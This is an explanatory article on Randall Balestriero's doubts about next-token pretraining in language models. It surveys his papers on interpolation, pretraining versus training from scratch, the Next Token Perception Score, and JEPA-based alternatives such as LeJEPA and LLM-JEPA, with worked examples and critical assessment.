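# Randall Balestriero's skepticism about what large language models learn and understand

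## Who Balestriero is and what he has said about language models

Randall Balestriero is an assistant professor of computer science at Brown University. Most of his research concerns the mathematics of deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that trains neural networks. These are programs whose behavior depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. He also questions the assumption behind much of current AI that training a program to guess the next word of a text is a good general way for it to learn about language and the world.

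Balestriero was born in France, studied in Toulon and Paris, earned a PhD at Rice University and was a postdoc at Meta's AI laboratory before joining Brown in the summer of 2024, according to Brown CS News' *Randall Balestriero Joins Brown CS As Assistant Professor*. At Meta he worked with Yann LeCun, whose criticisms of language models are broader and better known than Balestriero's. Much of his theory describes a network as a spline, a function made of many pieces, each applying one linear rule to its own region of inputs. His paper *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation* (2024) extended this description to language models, on the grounds that researchers knew very little about their inner workings.

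When Balestriero arrived at Brown, he told the department's news page that companies embellish their talk of human-level AI because their market value depends on it. He said current AI was closer to "a very effective information retriever" than to something that reflects on a question. He made that remark in passing, about the systems of 2024, and gave no argument for it. The account below draws on his papers and interviews, which do contain arguments, and not on social media posts.

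### How a language model learns

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network with very many parameters, trained mainly on text, that produces text one token at a time. A token is usually a word or part of a word. Before training, a program splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. This loses no information, because joining the tokens recovers the original text.

The network then reads a stretch of tokens and assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program looks up which token came next and computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave that token. The penalty is close to zero when p is near 1 and grows as p falls. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty. This is next-token prediction, and repeating it over an enormous body of text makes up most of pretraining, the first, general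 and most expensive stage of training. Fine-tuning later adapts the pretrained model to a particular task.

Nobody has to label the text an LLM trains on, because each next token serves as the answer. This is self-supervised learning, which means learning from the structure of the data alone. A vision network that learns to fill in the missing part of a photograph is another example.

The network turns each input into a representation, a list of numbers that later steps of the computation use. A list of 500 numbers is a point in a space of 500 dimensions, so one can study it geometrically, for example by finding which other inputs lie nearby. Some researchers hope that good representations will support a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including as a result of actions. A person uses a world model when they expect a cup to fall if it is pushed off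 a table.

Balestriero doubts that next-token prediction is always what produces a language model's knowledge. The case for training models this way is that predicting well requires knowledge. A model needs a fact to continue a sentence about the capital of Australia, and it needs some understanding of the argument to continue a proof.

### Tokens and concepts

He set out his doubts in *Prof. Randall Balestriero* (2025), an interview that the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk published on 23 April 2025. He and his colleagues wanted to know whether next-token prediction was "really making your network learn something about language and reasoning", so they compared pretrained models with networks trained from scratch on simple classification tasks. He also argued more generally that tokens are too fine-grained. Cutting text into tokens discards nothing, he reasoned, so a model that predicts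 them has to work very close to the raw data. He granted that people who work on language have it easier than people who work on images, since language is already a compressed form of knowledge, but he still thought the token was "probably too low level".

In Balestriero's example, a model has to complete a sentence that begins "I saw this movie for". The next words might be "ten minutes", "52 minutes" or "two hours", and nothing in the sentence settles which. Yet a reader already understands that a length of time is coming and that the speaker must have stayed in one place for more than five seconds. Balestriero asked whether anyone needs to be able to produce the "52" to understand that.

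Suppose that a hundred durations were equally likely in this example and that each took a single token. The best possible model would give each a probability of 1/100, and its average training loss would be log 100, about 4.6, however well it understood the sentence. A model that only had to predict "some length of time" would have a loss near zero. In information theory, the uncertainty about the token is the uncertainty about the concept plus the uncertainty about the token once the concept is known. Nearly all of the uncertainty here is about which token expresses the concept.

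The objection is therefore about waste, and it does not show that the model fails to learn the concept. A model that had learned nothing would spread its predictions over a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, and it can only get the penalty down to 4.6 by learning that a duration comes next. It can lower the penalty further by learning that films tend to last about two hours, which is a fact about the world. The number also matters sometimes, for instance if the next sentence says that the speaker missed the ending.

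Balestriero suggested a "concept token", a larger unit that he thought might be closer to the way people think. He did not say how to build one. The difficulty is that the task determines which details are needless. The 52 minutes are irrelevant to whether someone went to the cinema but essential to whether they saw the end. He touched on this problem in the same interview when he described a range of possible training schemes. Next-token prediction is at one end, and one can view it as a huge set of yes-or-no tasks, one for each token in the vocabulary. A single coarse task, such as deciding whether a review is favorable, is at the other end. He thought that perhaps five well-chosen tasks, somewhere between these extremes, could be enough for a fairly general representation, and that the right point in the range would depend on how many new tasks a model would be used for. He presented this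 as an open research question.

Balestriero has returned to the choice of what to leave out. It was a theme of *JEPA with Randall Balestriero* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Information Bottleneck. The episode was about the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), the kind of model he favors, which predicts representations instead of raw words or pixels. The theme came up again in February 2026 at the World Modeling Workshop, a three-day meeting he helped organize at Mila, the AI institute in Montreal. The organizers wanted to bring together fields that work on world models separately, and they counted research on LLMs among them. *Mila World Modeling Workshop*, a summary by Lambda, the company that co-hosted the meeting, lists language models among the subjects of the 50 accepted papers.

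On a panel with LeCun, Balestriero asked how a model should cope when different domains need different parts of its representation, since its internal space cannot hold a million things for every problem. An attendee recorded the exchange in *World Modeling Workshop 2026* (2026). LeCun proposed a hierarchy, with low levels predicting details over short periods and high levels predicting abstractions over long ones, and a separate module that sets up the model for each situation. Another panelist asked what would teach a system such a hierarchy and pointed out that language already provides one, since "walk across the room" and "step forward one meter" describe movement at different scales. Balestriero's question applies to any method that discards detail, including the one he prefers, though it does not express doubt about LeCun's program.

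### Knowledge without generation

The interviewer in *Prof. Randall Balestriero* worried that networks trained without pretraining might lose some understanding that the usual benchmarks don't detect. Balestriero replied that the benchmarks are biased against such networks. The field has concentrated on models that generate, so it judges models by how well they generate, including whether they can write out a good explanation with its intermediate steps. But a network might learn something without being able to generate anything. For example, a classifier that separates angry letters from friendly ones has learned something about tone, even though it cannot write a letter.

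He has also made part of this point in print. *LLM-JEPA* (Huang, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) observes that the pretraining, fine-tuning and evaluation of LLMs all depend on reproducing the input and on the ability to generate. When the interviewer suggested that generating is a kind of thinking, Balestriero partly agreed, saying that one probably does want a system to imagine what could happen, but not in token-by-token detail.

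This seems right as an argument about measurement, but it is not evidence against LLMs. A test that asks for generated text can also miss knowledge that an LLM has but fails to express. The demanding tests have some merit too, because a network can sort letters correctly by reacting to a few words, and asking it for an explanation is one way to find that out.

### What he grants to pretraining

Balestriero accepts the standard method for generating text, saying "there is no question this is what you need to do". His criticism concerns what he calls perception tasks, in which a model classifies an input, and he was careful not to describe those tasks as reasoning.

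He also described the weaknesses of small specialized models. A network trained from scratch to classify job advertisements by type may do this well and with few resources, but it can't determine which of two jobs pays more because it wasn't trained to do so. He expected pretraining to help with open-ended classification or reasoning, and he advised training from scratch only where the application will always involve the kind of data the network has seen. Specialized models are also harder to correct. An LLM gives a full answer that its developers can challenge and turn into further training material, whereas a classifier returns only "good" or "bad", which gives them little information for improving it.

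These concessions cover much of what people use LLMs for, such as writing, programming and answering questions nobody prepared them for. He still maintains that next-token pretraining is not the best choice for everything, and that a field which treats it as the default will sometimes use it where another method would work better.

### Do networks merely interpolate?

Balestriero co-wrote one of the better-known attacks on the idea that a neural network only interpolates, meaning that it fills in the gaps between its training examples and fails beyond them. Skeptics often use this geometric idea to express the worry about new questions. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) takes the usual definition of interpolation literally and examines how often interpolation happens.

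The definition uses the convex hull of the training data. For points on a line, the hull is the stretch from the smallest to the largest. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band pulled tight around them. In general, it is the set of all weighted averages λ₁x₁ + … + λₙxₙ of the training points, where the weights λ are zero or more and add up to 1. A network interpolates when a new input falls inside the hull or on its edge, and extrapolates when the input falls outside.

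In two dimensions, most new points land inside the hull of the training points, but in many dimensions almost none do. To be inside the hull, a point must lie between the smallest and largest training values on every coordinate. With 1,000 training points, a new point drawn from the same source has a 99.8 percent chance of falling within that range on any one coordinate. With 1,000 independent coordinates, its chance of doing so on all of them is about 14 percent. The hull is far smaller than the box these ranges describe, because a point inside it must also lie within the range of the training points in every slanted direction.

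The paper relies on a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988 for points spread evenly through a ball of d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point lands in the hull of the training points goes to 1 if there are more than 2^(d/2)/d of them, and to 0 if there are fewer. At 100 dimensions, that threshold is about 11 trillion points. The paper used CIFAR, a standard collection of small color photographs, in which each image has 3,072 dimensions and the training set contains 50,000 images.

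Real data are not spread evenly through a ball, and photographs arguably occupy a thin, low-dimensional surface within the space of all possible pixel patterns. Balestriero and colleagues tested whether such structure helps, using artificial data along a single bent line, which is one-dimensional but turns through many dimensions. It did not help, because the result depends on the number of dimensions in the smallest flat space that holds all the data, and a line with enough bends needs a space with many.

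Using a network's representations instead of the pixels did not help either. The researchers passed images through a network pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of about a million labeled photographs, and kept a few randomly chosen numbers out of the 512 in each representation. With 10 numbers, 90 percent of ImageNet's test images fell inside the hull of the training images, but this dropped to 26 percent with 20 numbers and 1 percent with 30. The paper also suggests that the opposite impression is so common because popular methods for flattening data into two dimensions hide which points lie outside the hull. The researchers used eight of these methods to draw the corners of a high-dimensional cube, each of which lies outside the hull of all the others, and many corners appeared to be surrounded by their neighbors.

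If interpolating means staying inside the hull, networks hardly ever do it, and they extrapolate even on images they classify correctly. The complaint that they "merely interpolate" is false in that sense. Whether an input lies inside the hull also cannot explain why networks succeed on some inputs and fail on others. Machine Learning Street Talk reported LeCun's view that the complaint is specious. The paper is more modest and ends with a call for a better geometric definition that tracks how well models handle new data.

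*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had made the same geometric observation a year earlier and traced it to a 2009 textbook. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) posed a more serious challenge in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*. He examined the last hidden layer of typical networks, the final representation before the output, and found most test examples inside the hull. He also found that the hull was the wrong measure, because closeness to the training data was a better guide to accuracy, and concluded that networks do interpolate.

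Both papers therefore reject the hull as a guide to performance, but a skeptic can still object that networks do well near their training data and worse far from it. The 2021 result does not address that objection, and Balestriero's remarks four years later fit it well. His classifier can sort new job advertisements even though nearly all of them lie outside the hull of the old ones. It fails on the question about pay because its training never included anything like that question.

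## His evidence that next-token pretraining is not always worth its cost

Balestriero's doubts about pretraining rest mainly on an experiment with text classifiers, which he presented at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine learning conference. *For Perception Tasks* (Balestriero and Huang, 2024) compares an LLM trained from random parameters on a small labeled dataset with a pretrained LLM fine-tuned for the same task. The tasks included sentiment analysis, spam detection and toxicity detection.

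They fine-tuned the pretrained model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which saves computing resources by leaving the original parameters fixed and training small matrices added to them. For example, a layer might multiply a list of 4,096 numbers by a square matrix with about 16.8 million entries. LoRA adds to that matrix the product of two thin matrices, one 4,096 by r and the other r by 4,096. If r is 32, the thin matrices have about 262,000 entries in total, 1.6 percent as many as the original.

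The network trained from scratch came close to the pretrained one and sometimes beat it. Balestriero and Huang concluded that pretraining often adds very little to final performance on such tasks, and they recommended considering training from random parameters even when labeled data are scarce.

### 350,000 parameters per example

Balestriero explained in *Prof. Randall Balestriero* that he had expected the pretrained network to outperform the random one easily, because it should already be able to reason about the world and need only a small adjustment. He thought the random network would either fail to train or overfit, memorizing its training examples and doing badly on new ones. Instead it trained smoothly with ordinary settings. He said it overfit less than a simple network does on MNIST, a beginners' dataset of handwritten digits.

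The language model he described had 7 billion parameters and about 20,000 training examples, or 350,000 parameters per example. That is 7,000 times the ratio of 50 for the vision network he compared it to, which had 50 million parameters and was trained on the million images of ImageNet.

A network with so many parameters can reproduce 20,000 labels in countless ways, many of them useless on new text, yet training arrived at one that works. Balestriero attributes this to implicit bias, the tendency of an architecture and its training procedure to reach some solutions and not others, even though nobody programmed that preference. He found the strength of this bias surprising because transformers, the family of networks behind LLMs, tend to overfit more easily than older designs when they process images.

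This names the phenomenon but doesn't explain it. Balestriero suggested that training might settle on a very simple part of the network, or that only the last few layers learn anything, but he and Huang had not yet tested either idea. Zhong and Andreas's *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) provides some independent evidence that the architecture contributes a lot. They trained only the parts of a transformer that encode its inputs and outputs and left the rest random, yet it was accurate on tasks such as addition and finding an item in a long sequence. Language models trained this way also wrote grammatical text, though most of it was nonsense. These tasks differ from judging the tone of a review, so the experiment makes Balestriero's explanation more plausible but does not confirm it.

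### Where pretraining wins and loses

In *Next Token Perception Score*, a follow-up from Balestriero's group, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) report accuracies for a similar comparison. They tested six models with between 270 million and 3 billion parameters on 12 datasets. They adapted the pretrained models with a linear probe, a more restrictive method than LoRA, by freezing the network, averaging its final representations over all the tokens in a text, and training only a simple classifier on that average. They also trained the same architectures from scratch, letting every parameter change. The accuracies below, in percent, are for Qwen2-1.5B.

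| Task | Pretrained, with linear probe | Trained from scratch |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sentiment of climate statements | 81.3 | 67.8 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 85.6 | 73.5 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 94.4 | 84.9 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 88.2 | 82.1 |
| Type of banking query | 89.4 | 82.4 |
| Biased language | 96.4 | 94.6 |
| Clickbait headlines | 99.6 | 99.0 |
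| Intent of a request | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| Spam text messages | 99.3 | 98.9 |
| Commonsense questions | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Emotion | 69.0 | 88.3 |
| Medical question pairs | 28.9 | 51.3 |

The pretrained model does better on 10 of these 12 tasks. Across all six models, pretraining does better in 51 of 71 comparisons and worse in 19, 12 of them on the emotion and medical datasets.

The sentiment results are awkward for Balestriero because sentiment is his standard example of a task that needs no pretraining, yet pretraining adds 6 to 14 points here, even with the weaker form of adaptation. The from-scratch score on the IMDB reviews is also modest. Maas and colleagues, who released those reviews in 2011, reached about 88 percent with a classifier that only counted words. A network with 1.5 billion parameters can evidently learn from a small dataset, but this may be partly because these tasks are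 easy.

Several of the ties are not very informative. Both methods are close to 100 percent on spam, clickbait and intent, so neither could score much higher than the other. On the commonsense questions, which have five possible answers, both do barely better than guessing.

Training from scratch did not succeed on the medical task either. The task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, so guessing gets about half the pairs right. The from-scratch networks score 51.5 percent at five of the six sizes and 51.3 at the other, so they seem to have learned nothing. The probes do much worse than guessing, which is strange for a two-way choice. This is possibly because each original question appears twice in the dataset, once with a matching question and once with a different one. If one pair is in the training data and the other is in the test data, a classifier that merely recognizes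 the original question will give the wrong answer.

Training from scratch therefore has a clear advantage only on emotion, where it leads by 15 to 24 points for five of the six models. Even there, the probe for Qwen2-1.5B had only about 9,000 trainable parameters, while training from scratch could change all 1.5 billion. The probe's low score means that a linear classifier cannot predict the emotion well from the averaged final representations, but the network may still encode the information in another form.

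### What equal accuracy can show

Balestriero reasoned that if pretraining taught a network about the world, the pretrained model should easily outperform one trained from scratch when labels are scarce. This assumes that the tasks require knowledge of the world. A network can detect most spam from the words in the message. A task that a network can master from a few thousand examples, starting with no knowledge, is a poor measure of how much another network knew beforehand.

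Final accuracy also doesn't show how many labels each method needed. Two methods that score the same after 20,000 examples could still have differed by a very large margin after 20. A random network can only guess until it has been trained on some labels. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could classify text from a written instruction with few or no examples and no change to its parameters.

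LoRA also restricts how far the pretrained network can move, and the network might have performed better if all its parameters had been fine-tuned. The models in the follow-up are from 2024, and the largest has 8 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. These experiments don't show whether the same pattern holds for much larger models.

The results show that someone with a narrow classification task and thousands of labels can sometimes do equally well without pretraining, but for the reasons above, they don't show that pretrained models lack understanding. Balestriero concludes that next-token prediction is not the best preparation for every task. A few such cases are enough to support that conclusion, and the emotion dataset may be one of them.

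The workshop paper's title makes a stronger claim, that the cost of pretraining outweighs its benefits for perception tasks. Whether that is true depends on who pays for the pretraining. A company should not spend months on pretraining solely to detect spam. But most people who need a spam filter can download a pretrained model, and adapting it with LoRA takes less memory than training all of its parameters. Cheng and colleagues could not train their 3-billion-parameter model from scratch on the IMDB reviews because it exceeded their graphics processor's memory, even when it processed one review at a time. Training from scratch saves money mainly when a much smaller network will do. On the Rotten Tomatoes reviews, a network of 270 million parameters did about as well from scratch as one of 3 billion.

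### The Next Token Perception Score

Cheng and colleagues designed the Next Token Perception Score to predict which tasks pretraining would suit. It measures the overlap between the features that help predict the next token and those that help with a particular classification task.

They derived the score for a simplified, linear model. If each representation has d numbers, a linear feature is a direction in d-dimensional space. The model may keep only k directions, so it has to choose the most useful ones. For next-token prediction, it adds up the representations of the first i tokens, compresses the sum to k numbers with a matrix V, and predicts the representation of token i + 1 from them with a matrix W. For classification, it adds up the whole text, compresses the sum with a matrix U, and predicts the label with a matrix Z. The best matrices minimize the average squared errors:

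- **Next token:** ‖WᵀVᵀ(sum of tokens 1 to i) − token i + 1‖²
- **Label:** ‖ZᵀUᵀ(sum of all tokens) − label‖²

Both problems have exact solutions. V spans the directions that best predict the next token, and U spans those that best predict the label. The score is then

NTPS = ‖PU‖² / ‖U‖²,

where P projects onto the space spanned by V, and ‖ ‖² adds up the squares of all the entries. In the smallest case, with d = 2 and k = 1, V might be the direction (1, 0) and U the direction (0.6, 0.8). Projecting U onto V leaves (0.6, 0), so the score is 0.36. It would be 1 if the directions coincided and 0 if they were perpendicular.

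In this linear setting, Cheng and colleagues proved that using V in place of U adds an error of at least C₁(1 − NTPS) and at most C₂(1 − NTPS), where C₁ and C₂ are positive constants. A perfect score therefore means no extra error. But the constants vary from task to task, so a higher score on one task than on another doesn't guarantee a smaller error.

To test the score on real networks, the researchers calculated it from the internal representations of eight pretrained models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. Datasets with higher scores tended to have higher linear-probe accuracy, but the way the researchers ran the test weakens this evidence. For each model, they tried every layer but the last and 19 values of k, then reported the combination that gave the strongest correlation. Trying hundreds of combinations on only 12 datasets per model makes it more likely that a strong correlation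 arose by chance. They also used training data for this test. The researchers acknowledge that there is not yet a way to choose the settings in advance, which a user would need in order to rely on the score for a new task.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models with LoRA. Accuracy rose most on the datasets with low initial scores, and the strength of this correlation ranged from 0.40 to 0.90, depending on the model. This fits the idea that pretraining had left more to fix on those tasks. It also suggests that a poor match can often be fixed with little compute, which weakens the case against pretraining.

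LoRA raised the score in 71 of 96 runs, but the effect depended heavily on the model. In the three largest models, with 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters, the score rose by at least 53 percent in 35 of 36 runs. In the five smaller models, it changed by at most 5 percent and fell in 24 of 60 runs. Cheng and colleagues suggest that small models lose some ability to predict tokens as they learn to classify better. The different settings chosen for each model may also contribute, because the score cannot exceed 1 and so has more room to rise if it starts low.

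The paper illustrates the mismatch with words from the emotion dataset. In the two leading directions for classification, joyful and sad words form separate groups. In the two leading directions for next-token prediction, they overlap and group by grammatical role instead. This reasonably shows which features matter most for next-token prediction, though emotion could still appear in the many directions not shown. Huang and colleagues later tried to improve the training itself by adding a JEPA objective to language models.

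### Rare tokens

Balestriero also thinks next-token prediction is wasteful because it has to handle many rare tokens. In *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024) found that networks learn rare tokens more slowly than common ones, and that weight decay makes the problem worse. Weight decay is a standard technique that penalizes large parameters, with a strength set by a number λ, usually to keep training stable.

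The damage barely shows in the usual average loss because that average counts every occurrence of a token equally. Suppose one common token appears 990 times in a 1,000-token text and ten rare tokens appear once each. If the loss on every rare token rises by 2, the average over the text rises by only 0.02, while an average that weights the 11 distinct tokens equally rises by about 1.8.

When Pinto and colleagues raised λ from 0 to 1 in networks they trained on film reviews, the ordinary loss rose from 0.051 to 0.068, and the loss that weights every distinct token equally rose from 0.066 to 0.163. Overall accuracy fell only from 98.8 to 98.7 percent.

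That accuracy is far too high for predicting unseen text, where many continuations are possible. The networks had largely memorized the 25,000 training reviews after about 26 passes over them. Large language models usually see most of their data once or a few times, so the effect may not be the same size in them. The researchers also argue on theoretical grounds that weight decay can make a network ignore the rarest tokens entirely, even with perfect training. Their argument assumes that the representation has at least as many dimensions as there are tokens in the vocabulary, whereas real language models have far fewer.

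In the 2025 interview, Balestriero connected this work to his classifiers. A network that only classifies reviews can ignore any rare token that doesn't affect the classification. He suggested that this may make the task easier to optimize and help explain why such a large network can learn it from so few examples. He also wondered whether parameters trained on a simple classification task might be a better starting point for next-token training than random ones. But those rare tokens include names and technical terms, which a general-purpose model needs to answer questions about those people and subjects.

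## The alternative he argues for: predicting representations

Balestriero's preferred alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, and most of his evidence for it comes from images. A JEPA starts with two views of the same thing, such as two parts of a photograph or two moments in a video. A network called the encoder turns each view into a representation. A second network, the predictor, uses the first view's representation to estimate the second's. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, which is the distance between that estimate and the second view's actual representation.

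Suppose the two views are the left and right halves of a photograph of a dog on a lawn. A reconstruction model has to produce every pixel of the right half, including the blades of grass. A JEPA only has to predict its encoder's representation of the right half, which can leave out the individual blades.

That freedom allows the encoder to give every input the same list of numbers. The predictor is then always right and the loss is zero, but the model has learned nothing. This failure is called collapse, and in a milder form the representations vary along only a few of their available dimensions. Reconstruction and next-token prediction are partly protected because their targets are fixed pixels or tokens, which the network cannot change to make its task easier.

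Many JEPAs guard against collapse by treating the two views differently. *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a separate target encoder processes the second view. Training does not adjust this encoder directly. Instead, its parameters often follow a slow-moving average of the first encoder's.

### The case against reconstruction

In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) argued that the features that matter most for redrawing an image are often the least useful for recognizing what is in it. They sorted the directions in pixel space by how much the images in a dataset vary along them. Photographs usually vary most in their broad patterns of light and dark and least in their fine detail.

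They then filtered the images in TinyImagenet, a collection of small photographs, and trained a classifier on what remained. The classifier reached 45 percent accuracy on test images using only the top directions, which accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the pixels. It reached 55 percent using only the bottom directions, which accounted for 20 percent of that variation.

A model that minimizes squared pixel error reduces that error most by learning the top directions, so it learns them first. The researchers observed this order in several autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. The models learned the lower directions far more slowly, which helps explain why reconstruction models keep getting better at recognition long after the images they produce look good.

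In another experiment, they trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in whether they also received a classification loss. Models with the same reconstruction error ranged from 50 to almost 90 percent accuracy on a ten-class set of photographs. Reconstruction error is therefore a poor measure of how useful the features are. But the more accurate models reconstructed images just as well as the others, so one network can do both tasks if something guides it toward the useful features.

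The mismatch also depends on the data. It was small for images without backgrounds and grew with higher resolution and more classes. Hiding parts of the image during training often reduced it. Balestriero and LeCun note that masking raises the ImageNet accuracy of one reconstruction method from about 50 to 74 percent. By contrast, they proved that adding Gaussian noise makes no difference in their linear model. Next-token prediction also hides what the network has to produce, so it is more like masking than plain copying. Balestriero and LeCun left language to future work, and the Next Token Perception Score later applied a similar measure of overlap to text.

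### When reconstruction is the better choice

Balestriero's next theory paper on the subject, *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), is more favorable to reconstruction. He wrote it with researchers at Genentech and Meta, and LeCun was not an author. It compares the two approaches on data that mix useful features with irrelevant noise. Both approaches use augmentation, which means randomly altering an input, such as by cropping it or adding noise, to teach the model what to ignore.

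The researchers solved both problems exactly for linear models. In the simplest version, each feature has a variance v in the data, and augmentation adds a variance a to it. A model with limited room keeps the features with the highest scores:

- **Reconstruction:** v² / (v + a)
- **Joint embedding:** v / (v + a)

The joint-embedding score is the share of a feature's variation that comes from the data rather than the augmentation. The reconstruction score multiplies that share by v, so it favors large features whether or not they are useful.

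A useful feature with a variance of 1 that augmentation leaves unchanged scores 1 under both methods. Suppose the data also has an irrelevant feature with a variance of 4, to which augmentation adds another 4. Its reconstruction score is 16/8 = 2, so a reconstruction model with room for one feature keeps the irrelevant one. Its joint-embedding score is 4/8 = 0.5, so a joint-embedding model with the same limit keeps the useful one. If the irrelevant feature instead has a variance of 0.5 and augmentation doesn't change it, its reconstruction score is 0.5, so the reconstruction model correctly drops it. Its joint-embedding score is 1, the same as the useful feature's, so the joint-embedding model cannot distinguish the two.

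Joint embedding is therefore the safer choice when irrelevant variation is strong, and reconstruction is safer when that variation is weak and nobody knows which augmentations to use. More data does not compensate for badly chosen augmentations in either method, although it does for a model trained on labels.

Van Assel and colleagues also tested deep networks on ImageNet photographs that they had pixelated, blurred or covered in noise. Between the mildest and most severe corruption, a reconstruction model lost an average of 25 percent of its accuracy, while two joint-embedding models lost 10 to 12 percent.

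The experiments used images and gene-activity data, so applying the result to language is an inference, though a natural one. People choose words to convey something, and a page of text contains much less irrelevant detail than a photograph of a lawn. Balestriero has called language an already compressed form of knowledge. If the irrelevant variation in text is weak, his theory predicts that reconstruction should work well there, which would help explain the success of LLMs. Evidence that predicting pixels is wasteful therefore does not show that predicting tokens is equally wasteful, which limits the case against LLMs.

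### LeJEPA

In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) considered JEPAs' existing safeguards against collapse fragile and poorly understood. To give JEPAs a sounder basis, they asked what distribution a model's representations should have if nobody knows which tasks the model will face. They concluded that it should be an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud of points that spreads equally in every direction.

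The argument for equal spread is easiest to see with a linear probe, which estimates how much each direction matters for a task. The uncertainty of each estimate is proportional to 1 divided by the variance in that direction. If two directions each have a variance of 1, the total uncertainty is proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. If the same overall variance is split into 1.9 and 0.1, that figure rises to about 0.5 + 10 = 10.5. A second proof supports the bell shape by showing that it minimizes a certain kind of error when the probe predicts from nearby examples.

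To push representations toward this shape, the researchers designed a penalty called SIGReg (sketched isotropic Gaussian regularization). Comparing two distributions directly in hundreds of dimensions is difficult, so SIGReg picks random directions and projects all the representations in a batch onto each one. Each projection is a list of numbers that should follow a standard bell curve. If the projections follow that curve in every direction, the representations' distribution must be an isotropic Gaussian.

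The test compares the averages of waves, such as cos(tx), with the values they would have if the numbers x followed a standard bell curve. For cos(tx), that value is e^(−t²/2), which is about 0.61 at t = 1 and 0.14 at t = 2. If the encoder has collapsed and every x is 0, the average is 1 at both values of t, so the penalty is large.

LeJEPA's full loss combines the JEPA prediction loss with SIGReg, and a single number sets the balance between them. LeJEPA needs no separate target encoder. A linear probe on a large vision transformer trained with it on ImageNet reached 79 percent accuracy across 1,000 classes. Training also remained stable in a model with 1.8 billion parameters.

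Models trained with LeJEPA only on galaxy images did better on those images than features from DINOv2 and DINOv3, large models that Meta trained on ordinary photographs. Like Balestriero's argument about text classifiers, this result suggests that a small amount of the right data can sometimes replace expensive general pretraining.

The same approach can produce a world model if the two views are a scene before and after an action, and the predictor also receives the action. A planner could then compare the likely results of several actions without generating images of them. In *LeWorldModel* (2026), Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, including Balestriero and LeCun, train a JEPA end to end, so that the encoder and predictor learn together from raw pixels.

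### Adding a JEPA to a language model

LLM-JEPA, which Huang and colleagues first released in September 2025, brings the idea to text without giving up next-token prediction. Its two views are different expressions of the same content, such as a description in English and the computer code that carries it out. The loss is

L = (next-token loss) + λ × d(Pred(Enc(Text)), Enc(Code)),

where Enc is the representation that the LLM forms at the last token of a view, Pred is the prediction made from it, d is a distance based on the angle between two representations, and λ sets the weight of the JEPA term. The LLM serves as its own predictor. It processes a few extra marker tokens after the text, and its representation at the last of them is the prediction.

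The table gives accuracies, in percent, for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters after fine-tuning. A regular expression is a pattern for searching text.

| Task | Next-token loss only | With JEPA term |
|---|---:|---:|
| Regular expressions from synthetic descriptions (NL-RX-SYNTH) | 57.3 | 71.5 |
| Regular expressions from people's descriptions (NL-RX-TURK) | 22.5 | 30.9 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 32.4 | 36.4 |
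| Database queries (Spider) | 47.5 | 50.6 |
| Factual questions (NQ-Open) | 20.1 | 21.6 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 69.4 | 70.5 |

The gains vary widely. On the synthetic regular expressions, OLMo, another 1-billion-parameter model, rose only from 87.1 to 87.5 percent. The researchers tried up to 20 settings of the JEPA term for each combination of model and dataset, which may account for some of the smaller gains. This tuning probably doesn't account for the gain of 14 points, because Llama still reached about 67 percent when they reduced λ to 0.01.

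The JEPA term roughly doubles the computation needed for training, since the network has to process the two views separately, but the finished model takes no extra computation to use. Huang and colleagues reduced the overhead by skipping the term on a random share of training batches. When they skipped it three-quarters of the time, training took 1.25 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning. For the same total computation, accuracy on the synthetic regular expressions was 73 percent with this much skipping, compared with 64 percent when they applied the term to every batch.

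LLM-JEPA still depends on next-token prediction. When the researchers removed that loss and kept only the JEPA term, the model produced empty outputs and scored zero. But adding the JEPA term did not make the model worse at predicting tokens, and ordinary training alone did not bring the two views' representations together. These results support the narrower claim that next-token prediction leaves something useful unlearned, at least during fine-tuning on small datasets.

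The evidence for pretraining is weaker. The researchers pretrained a model from random parameters on groups of paraphrases and then fine-tuned it to judge reviews. The JEPA term raised accuracy from 56.6 to 57.8 percent on Rotten Tomatoes, where guessing gets about 50, and from 26.5 to 27.2 percent on Yelp reviews with five possible ratings. Results from a model this weak provide little evidence about how the method would perform in a full-scale LLM.

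### What the extra loss improves

In *ER-JEPA*, Pu, Fan and Lian (2026) looked more closely at the synthetic regular expressions, where LLM-JEPA has its largest gain. Ordinary fine-tuning left an average of 889 errors on 2,000 test examples. In 718 of them, the model wrote too many tokens. LLM-JEPA corrected 53 percent of these overlong answers but only 21 percent of the answers that had the right length and the wrong content. About nine in ten of its corrections were to overlong answers.

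That makes the result weaker evidence of better abstraction. The benchmark counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the expected expression, so an answer with extra symbols at the end is counted as wrong even if it matches the same text. Much of the gain may come from learning where this dataset's expressions usually stop.

Pu and colleagues also found that LLM-JEPA kept making mistakes after its JEPA loss had stopped falling, even when the representations of the description and the answer were almost perfectly aligned. They added experience replay, which stores earlier training examples and mixes them into later updates. With the same amount of computation, accuracy rose from 68.8 to 83.7 percent. But a control that applied the additional loss only to the current examples reached about 81 percent, so most of the improvement did not come from revisiting old ones. The replay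 loss also includes next-token prediction, and these detailed tests used a single 1-billion-parameter model.

### Semantic Tube Prediction

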